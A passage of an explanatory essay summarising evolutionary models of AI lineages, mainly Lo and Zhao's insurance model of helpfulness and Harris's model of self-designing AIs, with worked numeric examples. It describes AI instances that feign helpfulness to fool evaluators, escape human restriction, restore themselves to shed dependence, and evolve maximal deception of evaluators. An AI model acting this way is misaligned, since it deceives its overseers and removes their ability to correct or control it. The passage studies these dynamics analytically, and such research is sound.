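Hendrycks's argument against reciprocity may not hold for AI lineages that need people to restart them after a failure. Lo and Zhao (2026) built a mathematical model of such lineages in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They start from a remark by the writer Samuel Butler, who supposed in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they couldn't exist without us. In the model, selection can favour AI systems that help people, but only under narrow conditions, which selection itself can undermine.

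### Instances, inherited helpfulness and shared failures

Lo and Zhao count AI systems in instances. An instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard model, so a larger model counts as several instances. A lineage consists of instances with the same inherited policy, such as those of one model family. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. An instance's offspring are the instances its earnings pay for in the next cycle.

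In each generation, an instance either gives up part of its resources to provide a service to people, such as maintaining infrastructure, or uses all of them to replicate. Lo and Zhao call the first action aligned and the second self-directed. Instances inherit a probability of helping, which differs between lineages from the start. If a lineage's probability is 80 percent, about 80 percent of its instances, determined by chance, help in any generation. The basic model has no cap on computing power, so a slow-growing lineage may become a smaller share of the population even if its number of instances doesn't fall.

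Occasionally a failure hits all instances at once, for example because they share hardware or a power supply. People then restore some of them. An instance that nobody restores leaves no offspring, unless its lineage can restore itself.

### Why helping can pay

These numbers are invented for illustration and don't come from the paper. Suppose a failure occurs in one generation out of five. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves 2 offspring and a helpful one leaves 1.5. After a failure, people restore every helpful instance and no self-directed ones, so a helpful instance leaves 1 and a self-directed one leaves none.

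A self-directed instance leaves 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 offspring on average, while a helpful one leaves 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.4. But a lineage that never helps dies out at the first failure. Long-run growth depends on the product of the growth factors, as it did for the bettors. This is what becomes of 100 instances after four normal generations and one failure, in any order:

| Share that helps | Growth in a normal generation | Growth in a failure | Instances after five generations |
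|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | × 2.00 | × 0 | 0 |
| 20% | × 1.90 | × 0.2 | 261 |
| 50% | × 1.75 | × 0.5 | 469 |
| 80% | × 1.60 | × 0.8 | 524 |
| 100% | × 1.50 | × 1.0 | 506 |

The best share is exactly 80 percent. Going from 80 to 100 percent would save a quarter more instances in the failure, but it would also reduce growth by about 6 percent in each of the four normal generations, and these losses together slightly outweigh the gain. After 100 generations, the 80 percent lineage would be only about twice as large as one that always helps.

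The same effect explains why a lineage does best to divide its members in proportion to each action's chance of success when the wrong action leaves no offspring. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) point out in *Alignment by Socialization* that an individual instance in such a lineage succeeds less often than one that always chooses the likelier action. If the chances are 80 and 20 percent, it succeeds 68 percent of the time instead of 80.

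Helping benefits a lineage in the invented example only because people choose whom to restore. If they restored half of all instances at random, helpful and self-directed instances would both leave 0.5 offspring after a failure. Helping would then slow a lineage's growth without any benefit, so the best share of helpful instances would be zero. Starting from 100 instances, a lineage that never helped would have 800 after five generations, and one that always helped would have 253.

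The same problem arises if helpful instances make people richer and people then buy more computers for AI of every kind. Self-directed lineages would benefit just as much without using any of their own resources to help people.

People can also reward helpful instances in normal generations. If a reward worth 0.5 offspring went only to helpful instances, it would make up for all the offspring they lose by helping in the example, and selection would favour lineages that always help. Lo and Zhao note that their general condition for this resembles Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of people's choices in place of relatedness.

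### Two thresholds

Let p be the probability of a failure and c the share of its resources that an instance gives up by helping. People restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they choose. Let h be a lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what people's restoration provides. If people give no rewards in normal generations, the best share of helping is

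p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and 1 if it is above 1. The first term is the value of helping as insurance. The second is subtracted because self-directed instances sometimes get restored anyway, either through people's mistakes or by their own lineage. In the invented example, p/c is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. If people choose with only 80 percent accuracy, the best share falls to 53 percent.

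Selection favours some helping only if people's accuracy is high enough,

s > [(1 − p)c(1 + h) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

and self-restoration is low enough,

h < (2s − 1)p / [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

The second column of figures below uses values with which Lo and Zhao illustrate their results.

| | Failures in 20% of generations, helping costs 25% | Failures in 2%, helping costs 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Best share of helping, perfect accuracy and no self-restoration | 80% | 20% |
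| Minimum accuracy, no self-restoration | 67% | 86% |
| Self-restoration at which helping disappears, perfect accuracy | 100% of human capacity | 20% of human capacity |

When failures are rare, people must choose very accurately, and even perfect accuracy achieves nothing once a lineage can restore a fifth as much as people can.

### How the conditions erode

Lineages may come to need people less. In the invented example, a helpful instance gives up a quarter of its resources and gains one offspring after a failure. If putting the same quarter into backup systems secured 1.1 offspring, the best lineage would still devote 20 percent of its resources to protection, but all of it would go to backups and none to people. Lo and Zhao find that the best share of helping drops abruptly to zero as soon as backups secure more offspring than helping does for the same resources.

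Dependence can also weaken without new technology if a fixed amount of human help is spread across more instances. Suppose an instance can secure 0.1 offspring by itself after a failure, and human help adds 1. The best share is then 72 percent. If the AI population grows tenfold, human help per instance falls to 0.1 and the best share falls to zero. Further failures may shrink the population enough to make helping worthwhile again. But these lineages can grow by about 10 percent per generation without human help, so in the long run the loss is permanent.

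People may also stop choosing carefully, because evaluating AI systems takes effort and those who leave it to others may benefit just as much. Lo and Zhao divide people into evaluators, who choose whom to restore, and others, who restore at random. With the numbers in the invented example, and evaluators who make no mistakes, selection favours helping only if more than a third of people evaluate. If everyone shares the benefits equally, evaluators leave fewer descendants than the rest and disappear. If evaluators keep part of the benefit, evaluation can spread, but only when enough people already do it.

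This part of the model treats evaluating as an inherited human trait, which seems too slow and too rigid. People can take up or drop the habit within a few years by copying one another, and a government could pay for evaluation with taxes. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could affect the outcome.

### When some helping is too little

Selection favours the share of helping at which AI lineages grow fastest, and people may need more than that. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful instances raise the growth of the human population and self-directed ones lower it, and that both effects become stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If there is no limit to this influence, people eventually need the share of helping to exceed

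harm / (harm + benefit)

where harm is the effect of one self-directed instance and benefit is the effect of one helpful instance.

If people choose perfectly in the invented example, but lineages can restore a quarter as much as people can, the best share of helpful instances is 60 percent. If a self-directed instance does as much harm as a helpful one does good, people need a share of 50 percent, so both populations grow. If it does twice as much harm, people need 67 percent, and the human population shrinks towards zero even though most instances are helping.

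The outcome can also depend on luck. If a smaller human population can restore fewer instances, a decline in population makes helping less worthwhile, which causes further decline. Growth likewise makes helping more worthwhile, which causes further growth. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 sequences of failures from one starting point. In 52 percent of them, helping exceeded the required share within ten human generations, after which the human population keeps growing. One successful run they show had five failures in the first human generation, and one unsuccessful run had a single failure. Early failures slowed the growth of AI and gave the human population time to expand.

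AI lineages that can't restore themselves at all are less dangerous in this model. If they harm people, fewer people remain to restore them, so the next failures hit the AI population harder and the human population can recover. Lo and Zhao prove that such lineages can't drive the human population to zero, provided AI's influence on human growth has a limit.

### Why harsher penalties can backfire

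People can also restrict systems they judge to be self-directed, for instance by withholding computing power. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty that reduces an instance's offspring, and compare four inherited types in a world without failures. Self-directed instances accept the risk of a penalty. Compliant instances give up 10 percent of their offspring to help people. "Display" instances give up 15 percent to appear helpful, and "escape" instances give up 20 percent to replicate where people can't restrict them. Evaluators misjudge 10 percent of the self-directed and compliant instances.

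| Offspring, relative to an unpenalised self-directed instance | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 10% | **0.91** | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Penalty of 30% | 0.73 | **0.87** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Penalty of 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | **0.85** | 0.80 |

Compliance does best only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. A smaller penalty doesn't offset what instances give up by helping, and with a larger one, compliant instances lose so much when evaluators misjudge them that pretending to comply becomes the better strategy.

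The upper limit depends on evaluators never penalising a display instance. If they mistakenly penalised 10 percent of those too, compliance would do best at every penalty above 12 percent. The assumption is reasonable when a system can fit its behaviour to a known test more closely than an honest system would, but less so when evaluators use several methods that systems can't predict.

People also need skills of their own to enforce penalties. Lo and Zhao assume that keeping those skills takes effort and helps only when AI fails. As failures become rarer, people rely more on AI and can impose only weaker penalties.

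Helpfulness that people established through penalties may fade when the penalties end. If people then restore and reward instances at random, and helping puts a lineage at a 5 percent disadvantage per AI generation, a lineage that always helps shrinks by about 92 percent relative to a self-directed one over 50 AI generations, or roughly one human generation. The decline can be much slower if people still choose with some accuracy which instances to restore and reward. In three simulated cases, at least 87 percent of actions in the first human generation were helpful on average, but the long-run share was between 20 and 48 percent. It typically took 12 to 45 human generations to come close to those levels, so early observations would have greatly overstated how helpful the populations would remain.

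Brennan and colleagues consider giving an agent a built-in prohibition that later experience couldn't undo, even if the prohibition was mistaken. Lineages without the prohibition could still outgrow those that have it.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The insurance argument holds only if failures are both frequent and severe. Lo and Zhao know of no record of such failures that could be used to estimate how often they happen. A less severe failure, which leaves some instances running, has the same effect in the formula as self-restoration. In the invented example, the best share of helping would fall from 80 to 40 percent if unrestored instances left 0.5 offspring instead of none.

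People must also be able to restore one instance without restoring another, which is hard when failures have shared causes. When people repair weights or infrastructure that a whole lineage depends on, helpful and self-directed instances both recover, and the choice between them is no better than random. In the part of the model where human help depends on the number of people, Lo and Zhao treat a software patch as serving every instance. People could still choose between lineages, or decide which instances get computing power after the repair.

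The 80 percent result also requires instances to act independently, but copies of one model with the same instructions may well all do the same thing. Lo and Zhao show that selection then favours either always helping or never helping. In the invented example, it would favour always helping only if self-restoration stayed below about 46 percent of human capacity, rather than 100 percent.

Finally, helpfulness has to be inherited. If developers reset it in every new model, the advantage of helpful lineages can't accumulate. If developers train it in, the change belongs to the second term of the Price equation and can be much faster than selection, as Lo and Zhao found when they compared selection with inherited learning. The outcome then depends more on what developers train for than on which lineages people restore.

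No data establish the parameter values, so Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations for each of several sets of assumptions. In the baseline, failures occur in 0.1 to 5 percent of generations, helping takes 2 to 50 percent, and lineages can't restore themselves.

| Assumptions | Combinations that favour some helping | Combinations that favour enough for people |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.9% | 2.4% |
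| More frequent failures | 24.1% | 11.9% |
| More accurate choices | 48.5% | 10.4% |
| Cheaper help | 31.7% | 20.1% |
| All three, and people need less help | 100% | 99.7% |

These percentages depend entirely on the ranges chosen, so they aren't probabilities of what will happen, but they show that several conditions have to be favourable at once. A reward in normal generations worth 20 percent of an instance's normal offspring raises the baseline figure from 2.4 to 36.4 percent. Without rewards, and with self-restoration at a tenth of human capacity, 95 percent of the baseline combinations favour no helping at all.

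### Programs that design their own successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) drops the assumption that offspring resemble their parents. In its model, programs design their own successors. People don't control the designs, but they decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and that amount is the program's fitness. The possible designs form a branching tree, and no line of descent returns to an earlier design.

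Fitness doesn't have to rise in such a population. If every program designs a worse successor, there are no fitter programs to select. Long-run success depends on how fast a program's whole line of descendants grows, which Harris calls its lineage exponent.

Fitness approaches the highest level the designs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy, which only makes exact copies of itself. Suppose 100 programs with a fitness of 2 produce 20 locked copies and 180 programs of a new design, whose fitness is 1 and whose successors are no better. Average fitness drops from 2 to 1.1. But the locked copies double every generation while the others only maintain their numbers, so after four more generations there are 320 locked copies and 180 others, and average fitness has risen to 1.64.

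High average fitness doesn't guarantee safety. Harris points out that if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, it doesn't help that nearly all the others are good.

Fitness may also include a reward for deception. Suppose people allocate computing power by a score to which real ability can contribute up to 3 points and misleading the evaluators up to 1. The maximum score of 4 requires both, so under the same two conditions selection drives both to their highest levels. Whereas display replaces genuine help in Lo and Zhao's model, a program in Harris's model can be fully capable and fully deceptive, because the two traits evolve independently and neither uses resources the other needs. This independence is a simplifying assumption, and a trade-off between the traits would change the result. Harris's model also leaves out communication between AI systems and designs that combine several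 earlier ones.

Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for deceiving evaluators. Programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. In Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, accuracy fell even though there was no human judge to deceive.
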